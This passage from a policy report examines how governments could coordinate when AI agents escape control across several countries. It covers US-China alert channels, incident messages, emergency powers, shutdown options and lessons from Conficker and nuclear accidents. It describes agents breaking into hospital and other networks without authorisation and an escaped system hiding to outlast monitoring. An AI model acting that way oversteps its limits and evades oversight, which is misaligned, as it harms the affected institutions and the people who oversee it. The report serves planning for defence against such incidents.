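On 20 September 2026, at trade talks in Manhattan, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. He kept export controls on AI chips out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the talks, which China's commerce ministry called the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to 每日经济新闻's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026).

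Xi and President Donald Trump approved the idea in Washington days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which provide for a dialogue on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House text uses Trump's term "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI". This difference is harmless in a summit statement, but both sides would need to mean the same thing by "incident" in an urgent message, and neither text defines it.

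The two governments have published very little else about the channel. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. When EconoTimes published *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) on 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The governments have not published a time limit for replies either.

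Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump told reporters that minimal safeguards would be good. When they asked what he meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, as iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports.

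The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that AI must never carry out major military actions on its own. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes that understanding. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's account includes keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems. Even a firm promise would not help D much, because although it might make a deliberate attack by an autonomous system less likely, D would still have to find out whether this incident was one.

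聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed the follow-up dialogue for November 27, but there seems to be no public confirmation that it took place. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The AI channel grew out of trade talks, so if the trade truce between the countries collapses, Beijing might suspend the channel along with the rest of the talks, as it did with military talks in 2022. The truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Because of the channel's origin, a warning may also go to officials at a finance ministry while soldiers and intelligence officers, who see only the intrusion, decide how to respond. The governments could avoid this by connecting the channel to the line that the military memorandum is meant to improve, but they have announced no such connection.

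### When to send a message

Experts interviewed by VOA disagreed about which incidents the channel should cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested including any case in which an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, expected governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She said both leaders should be told quickly if an incident involved the systems that control nuclear weapons.

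Triolo's trigger would cover a case like the Medicare break-in, which did no obvious damage, and Chan's would not. Triolo's is better for avoiding mistaken retaliation, because a security service may take a quiet break-in for espionage long before anything stops working. But there are many small incidents, so it could produce many messages. The risk reduction centres dealt with that problem by treating most notices as routine. Technical staff could exchange reports of any unauthorised entry in the same way, and pass on to ministers or leaders only those that might look like an attack. The duty to report should also cover unexplained incidents, because a government may not know on the first day whether its own case is an accident. Sisson's distinction is useful for deciding what to do later.

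A Chinese proposal is more demanding. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote that the November talks should settle which model behaviours count as serious loss of control, what each side must report and how soon, and what happens if a side fails to report. The article, carried by 华尔街见闻 as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, cites people involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side. The account does not speak for the government, but the article suggests that at least some in Beijing want more than a hotline.

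As Triolo points out, the channel, like a notification treaty, depends on domestic reporting rules for firms. Under California's and New York's laws, firms report to state offices, not to the Treasury.

### Reasons to distrust the channel

The main American fear is losing a lead. Trump told CBS News in November that he did not mind guardrails but did not want to fall far behind, and that China had no guardrails. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reports the interview and notes that Beijing does have complex rules on how people use AI. Most of the known incidents have involved American laboratories, so the United States would probably send more warnings than it received at first. Each warning would give a rival some information about American models, and officials who already restrict chip sales to China may ask what they are getting in return.

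Chan told the news agency AFP that Chinese AI laboratories are afraid to disclose anything that might hurt their reputation, because they already struggle to win trust abroad. Some insiders also consider Chinese models too weak to cause alarm by escaping control. Chan disagrees, and some evidence supports him. In October a group of investigators reported that AI agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent were seeking information from a map app. Tencent's AI division acknowledged "unintended web-browsing behavior" during tests of other firms' models, but said it had found no sign of deliberate targeting. Tencent's explanation may well be true, but outsiders could not verify it.

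Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be near the most the two countries can achieve. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations that cooperation is difficult because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. But he also thinks talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. A channel for communicating about accidents needs only modest trust, because each side benefits if the other does not retaliate by mistake.

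### What the first message should contain

Triolo expects an incident channel to last only if both sides can protect sensitive information. So a first message should give the receiver what it needs to stop the damage and check the sender's account, but little that would help it build or attack a model.

| Item | Use to the receiver | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's name, telephone number and time of the next message | Knows whom to ask and how long to wait | Almost nothing |
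| Statement that nobody authorised the activity, and the name of the firm | Can weigh accident against attack | A leading firm has lost control |
| Start time and the addresses the agents use | Can block the agents and check its own records | Some rented machines, and how long the firm took to notice |
| Systems the agents are known to have entered | Can protect them and look for others | What the firm's logs contain about the receiver's networks |
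| Next steps, each with a time | Can check whether the sender keeps its word | How fast the firm and its government can act |
| How the agents got in | Can close the same route elsewhere | A flaw it could use against others |
| The model's name and design | Little in the first hours | Unreleased research |
| Whether model weights got out, and where they are | Can judge whether a shutdown will end the matter | Where to find a copy to steal |

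The first five items belong in every message. The sender will be reluctant to name the firm, but the receiver may trace the rental accounts to it anyway, and the sender would then look guilty for leaving it out. The list of entered systems can look like the product of spying. The sender can reduce that suspicion by explaining that the list comes from the firm's own logs.

The sender should describe the route the agents took if the receiver is still exposed to it, since hospitals cannot defend themselves against an unknown flaw. It should tell the maker of the faulty software at the same time, so that the receiver has little time to exploit the flaw elsewhere. The model's design can stay secret. The hardest decision is whether to share the location of escaped weights, because only the receiver may be able to seize a copy on its territory, and it would then have the model's weights. The sender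 could first disclose that weights are missing and leave their location for a later exchange between leaders. It should never hide the loss, because the receiver would then expect the shutdown to end the danger.

In the four-country case, A might send D this, an hour after getting D's question:

> This is message 1, sent at 14.20 Greenwich time by the duty officer of A's incident centre, whose name and telephone number are below. The line is staffed at all hours. AI agents belonging to Firm X, a company in our country, are acting without its permission. Our government did not order or approve this. We do not yet know the cause. The agents have been using the 14 addresses listed below since yesterday morning. The firm's logs show that they entered one hospital network in your country with stolen passwords. They may have entered others. The firm will stop the agents it knows about at 15.00.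 Traffic from these addresses should then end. If it continues, tell us at once. Disconnect your backups now and keep your logs. Please confirm that your cyber response team has this message. We will write again at 16.20, even if we have learned nothing new.

D can check the promise about 15.00 without trusting A. If the traffic stops on time, D knows at least that someone in A can control the machines and has chosen to stop them. That does not prove an accident, since an attacker could also call off an attack, but it removes the most urgent reason to retaliate. If the traffic continues, D learns within forty minutes that the firm does not control all the agents or that the message was false.

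D should take as much care with its question, describing what it has seen, asking whether A recognises it, and stating that D has not yet decided what it is. The question reveals which systems are vulnerable and how well D monitors them, so D can leave out the hospital's name until A replies. But D should include at least some of the addresses, because A's firm cannot search its records without them.

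Both governments can translate the fixed parts of such messages beforehand and practise with invented incidents. If they do not, the accidents of 1995 and 2001 suggest that a warning between Washington and Beijing will go unanswered for half a day or reach an official who does not know which soldiers and engineers are studying the intrusion. To check for both faults, either government could send a test message on an ordinary weekend, ask for a reply within an hour from the cyber team on duty, and see whether the reply comes late or from the wrong office.

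## Who takes charge, with what powers, and for how long

D knows from A's message what has happened but still cannot switch off the machines in B and C. In the four-country case, settling who would shut down what took 24 hours, longer than any other stage, partly because so many parties were involved. Four governments, the firm, two computing providers and the hospital make eight parties, or 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 pairs, and each pair may be exchanging its own version of events. If one of the eight acts as lead body, convening the others and keeping a shared record of events, only seven lines of communication are needed.

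"Taking charge" covers three jobs. Convening means bringing the parties together and recording what they know and have promised. Technical advice means estimating what the system can do and which measures would stop it. Ordering means compelling someone to act under threat of a legal penalty. As Mengesha points out, no single actor has authority across all the areas an AI emergency could affect, so a search for one organisation to do all three jobs is likely to fail.

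### How the radiation plan divides the work

The nuclear field separated these jobs after Chernobyl. In September 1986 the IAEA and other organisations set up a standing committee on radiation emergencies, according to the IAEA's *Coordination of inter-agency response*. The committee maintains the IAEA's *Joint Emergency Management Plan of the International Organizations* (2017), which has 18 sponsors, including WHO and Interpol.

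| Job | Who does it under the plan |
|---|---|
| Convening | The IAEA for the response as a whole; WHO for public health; OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office, for disaster relief |
| Technical advice | The IAEA on reactors and radiation doses, WHO on treatment, the World Meteorological Organization on wind, the Food and Agriculture Organization on farming |
| Ordering action | Each state, on its own territory |

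The IAEA's role is mostly administrative. It checks that a warning is genuine, opens a permanent line to the state where the accident happened, and posts the warning on a protected website. It then telephones the states most at risk if they have not confirmed receipt. A call like this would have alerted Services Australia to OpenAI's email. The IAEA can also hold video meetings of the organisations, and the secretary writes and circulates the minutes.

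The plan gives the IAEA no power over the accident state. The agency assesses how the accident is likely to develop, but first tries to agree on its conclusions with that state. If they cannot agree within a reasonable time, the IAEA's Director General decides what to do next. The agency never publishes an assessment without the state's knowledge. These rules keep the state communicating with the agency, but they cause some delay when the state is wrong or evasive.

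### A new mission in the middle of an epidemic

In 2014, WHO and OCHA were already responsible for convening the response to Ebola, but the outbreak became too large for either to manage. On 17 September, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon proposed a mission that would put the relevant UN bodies under one operational structure. The General Assembly agreed unanimously two days later. *Statement by the Secretary-General on the establishment of the United Nations Mission* (Ban, 2014) set out the mission's five aims: to stop the outbreak, treat the infected, ensure essential services, preserve stability and keep the disease out of other countries.

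By then, 42 days had passed since WHO declared an emergency, and WHO (2014) had counted more than 2,500 deaths. The formal decision took two days, but the mission then had to find staff, vehicles and offices. It put its headquarters in Accra, Ghana, a country with no Ebola cases.

The mission closed on 31 July 2015 and handed oversight back to WHO. The UN considers that it achieved its core objective of expanding the response on the ground, but this is a self-assessment, and outsiders cannot easily separate the mission's effect from that of other responders. American and British soldiers were building treatment centres at the same time, and new cases in Liberia fell during October while the mission was still setting itself up. *Mission to Stop Ebola* (2017), a review by the International Peace Institute in New York, opens with the question of whether the UN needed the mission at all.

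A new body may be worth creating in an emergency that lasts a year, but it would be useless in the four-country case, because formal approval alone would take two days and the last backup would be lost by then.

### Two evacuation distances at Fukushima

On 12 March 2011, Japan ordered everyone within 20 km of the Fukushima plant to leave, and three days later it told people between 20 and 30 km away to stay indoors. On 16 March, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission advised Americans within 50 miles (about 80 km) to leave. Spain told its citizens to keep 120 km away. About 78,000 people lived within 20 km of the plant, and roughly two million lived within 80 km.

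The governments disagreed partly about the facts. The commission's chairman believed the pool of used fuel at unit 4 had lost its water, which could have led to a large release. A Japanese helicopter crew had seen water in it, and later inspections confirmed the fuel had stayed covered.

Moving people would also have been harder and more dangerous for Japan than for the United States. Japan would have had to move two million people, including hospital patients, and dozens of patients died during or soon after the evacuation of the smaller zone. The United States was advising only a few of its citizens to leave. Both governments could have been right, because a less dangerous and disruptive measure can be justified on weaker evidence. But Japanese residents 40 km from the plant heard their own government say they were safe while the United States told its citizens to leave.

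During the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, the IAEA could only advise Japan. On 30 March it announced that radiation in Iitate, a village about 40 km from the plant, exceeded one of the agency's criteria for evacuation, and it asked Japan to assess the situation carefully. Japan put the village in a new evacuation area on 22 April.

Under the joint plan, the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency now surveys what other governments recommend during an accident, and the IAEA posts the results for officials. Each government can then see how its advice differs from the others' and explain why, even if they don't agree on how far people should stay from the site. An AI emergency would need the same service, because one country might tell its hospitals to disconnect from a cloud provider while its neighbour called the provider safe.

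### The dollar loans of 2008

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, banks outside the United States could no longer borrow the dollars they needed to repay their debts. Their own central banks could create euros or yen, but only the US Federal Reserve could create dollars.

The Federal Reserve supplied dollars to other central banks through swap lines. The European Central Bank, for example, swapped euros for dollars at that day's exchange rate and lent the dollars to banks in the euro area. On an agreed date it returned the dollars with interest and got its euros back at the original rate. If a bank failed to repay, the European Central Bank took the loss.

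Three days after Lehman's failure in September 2008, the Federal Reserve added $180 billion to its dollar swap lines with foreign central banks and opened new ones with Japan, Britain and Canada. By mid-October it had removed the limit for four central banks, and by the end of the month it had lines with 14. The amount outstanding peaked at about $580 billion in December, and the borrowers repaid everything.

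The Federal Reserve could act this quickly because the law let it lend in this way without a vote in Congress. It had used swaps since 1962 and had opened lines with the European and Swiss central banks in December 2007, so the contracts were ready. Lending was also in the United States' own interest, since desperate foreign banks would otherwise have sold American assets and driven up American interest rates.

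The most useful feature for an AI emergency is that the central banks divided the decisions. Each knew its own banks and took responsibility for them, so the Federal Reserve didn't have to judge hundreds of foreign ones. Similarly, A needs an office in B that knows the computing provider, has the legal power to suspend an account and has agreed beforehand to use that power. A then doesn't need to investigate the provider itself.

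But the Federal Reserve chose which countries to help and turned others down, including Iceland, whose banks collapsed in October 2008. An arrangement among a few capable institutions can be fast, but it leaves everyone else dependent on their goodwill.

### What makes a crisis produce cooperation

Chatham House compares the 2008 financial crisis with the WannaCry worm and COVID-19. It concludes that the response to the financial crisis succeeded because four conditions held at once: the crisis harmed all the major economies, capable institutions already existed, the cause was clear, and a few people had the authority to act. In the pandemic, governments disputed the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines, while WHO had no enforcement powers.

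The WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. In Britain, the new National Cyber Security Centre could coordinate the response because people had confidence in its technical skill. However, some hospital trusts had already shut down their own systems for lack of early advice. The attack led to little change internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a procedure ready.

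Three cases cannot show that all four conditions are necessary. Chernobyl hurt some countries far more than others and still produced a treaty within five months. Chatham House also focuses mainly on lasting reform after a crisis, which requires more agreement than a shutdown does. Still, the four conditions suggest that the prospects for coordination on AI are poor. In the Medicare case, an American firm's agent harmed only Australia, and for a week after the break-in at Hugging Face, nobody outside OpenAI could identify the cause. Governments can decide in advance which institution will convene the response and who may give orders, even though they cannot control whether the harm is shared or its cause is obvious.

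### Candidates for an AI lead body

A UN office has the best claim to represent everyone. D belongs to the UN whether or not it has an AI industry, and so do China and the United States. As Chatham House suggests, such an office could start without a treaty. But it would have no access to developers' logs and few people who could interpret them at short notice.

Political support for a global body comes mostly from outside Washington. Xi called last summer for early warning and emergency response systems for AI, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in November that it was "past time" for international frameworks, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Neither proposed a particular UN office as the lead body in those remarks.

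At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". He also said that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

This rules out an international body that could give American firms orders, at least under this president, but not necessarily a convener without that power. Trump had agreed to an incident channel with China two months earlier, and the IAEA coordinates nuclear emergencies without being able to give orders. A government that wants American participation would be wise to call the new body a duty office and keep rule-making out of its mandate.

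The network of AI safety institutes has the strongest technical claim to take charge, but the institutes are better suited to advising than to convening. Its members have tested models together, and some have agreements with developers that give them access other public bodies lack. Chatham House proposes giving the institutes a formal role in emergencies and having the network host rapid-response teams. It concedes that politicians would first have to settle rivalries with other national agencies and secure the institutes' funding and legitimacy. China is outside the network, and an institute may learn of an incident late. Australia's institute learned of the Medicare break-in about nine days after OpenAI's email arrived.

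A group of capable states could act faster than the UN, because it would include the countries that host the developers and data centres. Its core could be the United States and nine partners, including Britain, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*, these countries signed a declaration on 15 November 2026 about protecting sensitive technology, critical infrastructure and supply chains. The declaration did not set up an emergency service, and China and the European Union did not sign it. Chatham House considers response teams among allies the most feasible start, but warns that after 2008 the countries left out of the negotiations had to accept rules written by others.

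The United States and China could do more by themselves than any other pair, since most of the leading developers answer to one of them. Only two governments would have to agree. Both support an incident channel, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for a habit of talking before an emergency. But D would have no part in those talks, even when its hospital is the victim. And if trade officials staff the channel, they can use it to pass on a warning but not to run a response.

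The remaining candidates are the firms, which have the logs and can stop their own runs within minutes. Several of the largest already exchange information on risks through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Mengesha regards developers as the natural starting point for coordination, although a public authority would run his registry. However, a firm that leads the response to its own accident has a conflict of interest and also decides what the others learn. Irregular and Google both faced such a conflict when they kept quiet in public about the break-ins.

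The three jobs do not have to go to the same candidate. For an incident between the United States and China, their own channel is the only realistic convener at present. For other incidents, the convener could be a small duty office run by a group of willing states, open to any victim and advised by the safety institutes. The UN could pass warnings to countries outside the group. Mengesha notes that the United States already names one agency to convene the operators in each critical sector, such as energy or water, so that nobody has to choose a convener during a crisis. Naming a convener in advance could also work between countries, even if the first choice is imperfect.

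### Who can order a shutdown

Whoever convenes, the orders have to come from governments, and their legal powers fit the task badly.

| Jurisdiction | Power it could use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Under a 1977 sanctions law, the president can declare an emergency over a foreign threat and block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. A communications law lets him close wire networks in war or under threat of war. | Neither law fits an American firm that loses control of its own model at home |
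| European Union | Under the AI Act, the Commission can ask a firm to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Act generally does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market |
| China | The State Council can approve temporary limits on network communications in a region during a serious security incident | The measure cuts off everyone in the region |

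American regulators act quickly in industries where firms need a licence. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order, three days after its second fatal crash. AI developers hold no federal licence that an agency could suspend. A president could still give an order, but the firm might not obey it. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills, which he had justified by the Korean War, because no law authorised it. Most firms would probably cooperate in an obvious emergency, so the legal power to compel a firm matters when the firm believes its model is harmless and the government disagrees.

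The gap in the European Commission's powers is just as serious. If agents escape during an internal test, as OpenAI's did, the Commission might have no power to recall a model the firm has never released.

China has the broadest powers and the most developed planning. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* proposes adding frontier AI to that planning. China's framework has four phases (prevention, warning, response and recovery), and the paper finds that the first two still lack concrete mechanisms for AI. It proposes using safety policies like those Western developers have adopted. Under such a policy, a firm tests each model for dangerous capabilities before release and commits in advance to the safeguards each result would require.

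The proposal suits officials who already work from graded plans, and a test result could serve as a trigger. But tests before release would reveal little about agents that have already escaped, and the proposal depends on firms testing their own systems honestly.

None of these powers reaches machines abroad, so only B and C can compel the providers on their soil.

### Limits on emergency powers

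A power to switch off computers is easy to abuse. After riots in the Chinese region of Xinjiang in July 2009, the authorities cut off most of the region's internet access for about ten months. A government could similarly use an AI emergency to silence critics or cripple a foreign competitor.

Chatham House proposes contingency powers that start automatically when a defined trigger occurs. They would let a government demand data quickly, restrict a system temporarily and open international channels, all under court supervision. Such powers need an objective trigger, a narrow scope and an expiry date that is hard to ignore. US presidents can renew a national emergency every year, and they have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. British emergency regulations, by contrast, lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament does not approve them.

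The usual objection to limits is that they slow the response, and some do. In the four-country case, the response takes 44 of the 48 hours available if B and C have made their promises in advance. A six-hour court hearing before the suspension would extend it to 50 hours, and the hospital would lose its backup. The judge should therefore review a short-term order within a day or so after it takes effect.

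A narrow scope can also cause delay. If an order lists 14 addresses and the agents move to a fifteenth, officials need another order. They can avoid this by writing the order to cover one firm's agents wherever they run, instead of a list of machines.

The other two limits, an objective trigger and an expiry date, can save time. With an objective trigger, an official only has to show that the event occurred, not argue about how bad it might become. An expiry date limits the harm from a mistaken order, so a cautious official can act on weaker evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shutdown does 1 unit of harm a day and prevents 100 units if the emergency is real. An order likely to last 30 days is justified only if the probability of a real emergency is above 30%. For an order that expires after two days, the threshold is 2%, assuming that two days are enough to find out whether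 the emergency is real and that officials can renew the order if it is.

### Standing down

Governments have planned better for the start of nuclear emergencies than for the end, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA offers guidance on lifting nuclear emergencies*. The IAEA guide considers a situation stable when the source is under control, nobody expects further significant releases or exposures, and the future course of events is well understood. The transition from then until the emergency formally ends may take a day for a small accident and up to a year for a large one. The emergency can end at different times in different areas.

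OpenAI did not meet these conditions when it resumed its hacking tests on 7 July 2026. It had repaired its package server but did not understand what the agents had been doing, so it had no basis for predicting what would happen next.

WHO declares an Ebola outbreak over when 42 days have passed without a new case, because that is twice the longest usual incubation period. Liberia reached that point in May 2015 but had new cases by the end of June.

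An escaped AI system has no incubation period, but a quiet interval would still tell responders something. If a surviving copy had a 10% chance of revealing itself each day, the chance that it would stay hidden for 42 days is

0.9⁴² ≈ 1.2%

The calculation fails if the system is waiting on purpose, since it could outlast any period that officials announce. Silence should therefore be only one of several conditions:

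- The developer has accounted for every copy it started, and someone outside the firm has checked the count.
- The victims have closed the route the agents used and changed the stolen passwords.
- The known addresses have stayed quiet for a period that responders keep to themselves.
- The developer can explain why the agents acted as they did.

If the model weights have escaped, these conditions may never be met. The IAEA guide has a category for accidents that leave contamination behind, in which the emergency ends and authorities manage the remaining exposure for years. Governments could treat escaped weights the same way, ending the shutdown orders while they keep searching for copies.

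Each country must decide for itself when its emergency is over. Under the joint radiation plan, the IAEA announces only the end of its own response, and the other organisations follow their own criteria. The body convening a response to an AI emergency could do the same if it first asked whether any member was still detecting the agents, because otherwise country D might restore its hospital and declare the matter closed while country C was still finding affected machines.

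Until governments name a convener, several bodies will probably start convening, with none able to settle a conflict between them. The computing provider in B would notice first. D's cyber team would ask it to cut off the rented machines, while A's police would ask it to keep them running as evidence. If both requests were still open an hour later because nobody could tell the provider whose decision counted, the agents would still be running.

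## Stopping a system that runs in many countries at once

Suppose the provider in B gets one clear order and cuts off the rented machines. The agents in C keep running until C's provider does the same, and if some have reached a fifth country, its government has to act too. Each extra country adds a chance of a refusal, a mistake or an unanswered call.

The best-documented attempt to stop one system in so many places began in early 2009 and targeted Conficker, a computer worm that had infected millions of Windows computers in nearly every country.

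### How Conficker got its orders

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft had released a patch for a flaw that the worm exploited. Many computer owners had not installed the patch. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that sensors at SRI International, a research institute, recorded about 3,000 infected computers an hour trying to break in on the first afternoon and 115,000 an hour by the next morning.

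The worm did little damage by itself, but it gave its unknown creators a way to send orders to every infected machine. Each day, every machine used the same formula to produce a list of 250 web addresses, then tried them all for new instructions. The creators could run the formula too, so they only had to register one of those addresses and post their instructions there. The machines accepted only instructions with the creators' digital signature, so nobody else could use the addresses to command them.

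Researchers soon worked out the formula and could list each day's addresses in advance. If they registered an address first, Conficker's creators could not use it. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) recounts that a small firm called Support Intelligence was registering 500 addresses a day at its own expense, but this could not last. Another security firm had tried the same method against an earlier network of infected computers. It could not afford to continue, and the criminals regained control after about two weeks.

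On 3 February 2009, researchers, Microsoft and the FBI met in Atlanta with several registries and ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses. A registry keeps the list of all addresses with a particular ending, such as .com or .uk. The registries agreed to block Conficker's addresses, and ICANN waived its fees. China's registry joined soon afterwards. By 12 February, when Microsoft announced the coalition and offered $250,000 for information leading to the conviction of Conficker's creators, the group had secured every address Conficker was due to use over the next ten days.

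The worm's creators responded within weeks. From 1 April, a new version would produce 50,000 addresses a day instead of 250, spread over 110 domain endings instead of eight. Most of these endings were national. Each infected machine would try 500 of the addresses. Infected machines could also pass updates directly to one another.

The coalition, by then called the Conficker Working Group, had less than three weeks to persuade registries in more than 100 countries to help. ICANN had never tried to coordinate an emergency response with all the national registries. Some of its contact details were wrong, and others were for people without the authority to act. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it. Others wanted a court order before they would block any domains, and Piscitello points out that even a day in court can hinder the response when the list of domains to block changes daily.

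Nothing visible happened on 1 April. The Rendon Group reports that the coalition had blocked every address, but also that a few registries thought blocking would break their national laws. About a week later, the attackers used direct connections between machines, which address blocking could not stop, to install a spam program and a fake antivirus product.

### What the group achieved

The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the coalition, and nearly all thought the coalition had kept the worm's creators from regaining control of its older versions. Those versions were still on at least five million computers a year after the worm appeared, so control of them would have been valuable. But the members were judging their own work, and according to the group's review, the creators may never have planned a large attack, or the publicity may have scared them off.

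The members were much harsher about the effort to clean infected machines, which one called an "absolute failure". The coalition could stop a computer from receiving commands, but only the owner could remove the worm, and many owners used pirated copies of Windows or never installed security patches. According to Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the coalition's documents, anyone who still finds Conficker on a network has very old infected machines running there.

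The coalition therefore had no obvious point to stop. Volunteers worked nights and weekends and burned out. Nearly all the national registries agreed to continue until the end of 2009, but some later withdrew. When the interviewer asked members what advice they would have given themselves a year earlier, they most often said to prepare for a longer effort.

In March, the coalition failed to register two of the older version's addresses (another passage of the review gives three), which let more machines fetch the new version. In all, nearly a million computers switched to the new version. Some addresses on the worm's lists already had legitimate owners. One belonged to Southwest Airlines, whose website could have collapsed on 13 March under the traffic from infected machines, but the airline redirected the address in time. The coalition also took a few harmless websites offline by mistake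 but restored them quickly.

### The arithmetic of unanimity

Suppose each of the 110 registries cooperates with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that all of them do so is

0.99¹¹⁰ ≈ 33%

With the eight endings of the earlier version, the chance of unanimity would have been 92%. For a 95% chance among 110, each registry would need to be 99.95% reliable, and few organisations are that reliable even at simple tasks. The coalition also had to succeed every day. If it had a 99% chance of blocking everything on any one day, it would have a 74% chance of getting through 30 days without a gap.

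A single refusal could matter a great deal. Each machine tried 1% of the day's addresses, so it had a 99% chance of missing any particular one. But if one registry blocked nothing, its equal share of the list would be about 455 addresses. If the authors registered all of them, the share of machines that would find at least one that day is

1 − 0.99⁴⁵⁵ ≈ 99%

The assumption of independence is too simple. Several registries may work from the same faulty list or wait for the same legal advice, and so fail at the same time. If all 110 always made the same choice, they would all cooperate 99% of the time. Unequal reliability, by contrast, lowers the chance of unanimity, to zero if even one registry is certain to refuse.

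Unanimity is more likely when fewer operators have to decide. One company, Afilias, ran the technical side of about a dozen national domain endings. If 60 operators had managed all 110 endings, each with the same 99% reliability, the chance of unanimity would have risen to 55%. A few large computing providers run AI data centres in many countries, so an agreement with one provider's head office could replace a dozen agreements with local managers, if local law allows those managers to follow head office's instructions.

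Partial cooperation is also worth more in some emergencies than in others. In the earlier example, a runaway AI system doubles its number of copies every day. If governments shut down 90% of the copies, the rest need log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 days to return to the original number. Shutting down 99% gains 6.6 days. Responders can therefore gain time without unanimous agreement, but they have to use that time to reach the places they missed.

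### From stopping a model to restricting the internet

Responders have five main ways to contain an AI system, listed here from the least to the most disruptive.

| Measure | Who can order it | Who must agree | Cost to bystanders | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer stops the model | The firm, or its government where the law allows | One firm | Customers lose the service if the firm withdraws the whole model | Stolen or openly published model weights |
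| Computing providers cut accounts | Each provider, or the government of the country where the machines are | Every provider the system uses | Customers lose their machines if the provider picks the wrong account | Machines that belong to someone else |
| Victims isolate their networks | Each victim | Every victim | Patients or customers lose services | The source of the intrusion |
| States close data centres | The state where each one stands | Every state that hosts copies | All other users of the data centre lose service | Copies in other countries |
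| States restrict the internet | Each state, on its own territory | Many states and network operators | Almost everyone | Copies already running on machines that are cut off |

**Stopping the model** needs the fewest decisions. A firm can end one task with almost no effect on others, but withdrawing the model entirely would also interrupt hospitals and businesses that depend on it. Vox notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, so the firm would have to carry out a single decision in several places and needs an up-to-date list of where its copies are. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping even its own tests.

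A developer cannot recall weights it has published for anyone to download. Even if only 1,000 people had copies and each had a 99% chance of deleting them on request, the chance that all would do so is about 1 in 23,000. But publication alone is not a loss of control, so in an emergency involving an open model, responders would look for the particular copies acting without permission, and would need help from whoever owns the machines running them.

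**Cutting accounts** can stop those copies without the developer's help. The provider usually cannot tell what a customer's programs are doing, so it has to trust whoever requests the cutoff. A mistake can be serious. In May 2024, Google accidentally deleted the cloud account of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, and more than half a million members could not see their savings for about a week. The fund recovered using backups it kept with another company. A provider can reverse a mistake much faster if it suspends the account and preserves its disks, which investigators will also want.

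**Isolating a network** lets a victim act without waiting for anyone abroad. Ireland's health service switched off all its computer systems in May 2021, after criminals encrypted many of them. Hospitals cancelled many appointments, and restoring everything took about four months. In the four-country case, D's hospital could protect its last backup in minutes by disconnecting it, with far less disruption than disconnecting the wards. But the agents could still enter another hospital's network, so isolation only gains time for other measures.

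**Closing a data centre** stops a system even if nobody knows which account it is using, but it also disrupts service for every other customer in the building, many of them abroad. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted British banks and the website of Britain's tax authority. A government that closed such a site would cause similar disruption. It would also need to know which sites contain machines powerful enough to run the model, which is easier for a state that keeps a register of large computing clusters.

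**Restricting the internet** is possible within one country. Egypt cut off almost all its connections for five days in early 2011, and the OECD estimated the direct cost at $90 million or more. The Egyptian government had to instruct only a few large network operators. No government can instruct every operator in the world, and disconnecting one country does not stop copies of the system running elsewhere.

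The measures can overlap. If B's provider needs four hours to act on a request, including three to check that it is genuine, it can start checking while the firm in A tries to stop the agents itself. If the firm fails and the check is complete, the provider can act within an hour.

### Quick cut-offs and slow escalation

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, the framework that supplied the distinction between accidental and adversarial loss of control, also proposes how drastic a response should be. Gruetzemacher sorts containment into three classes:

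- Class 0 affects no more than a single data centre. It includes closer monitoring, isolating particular systems and switching off a model.
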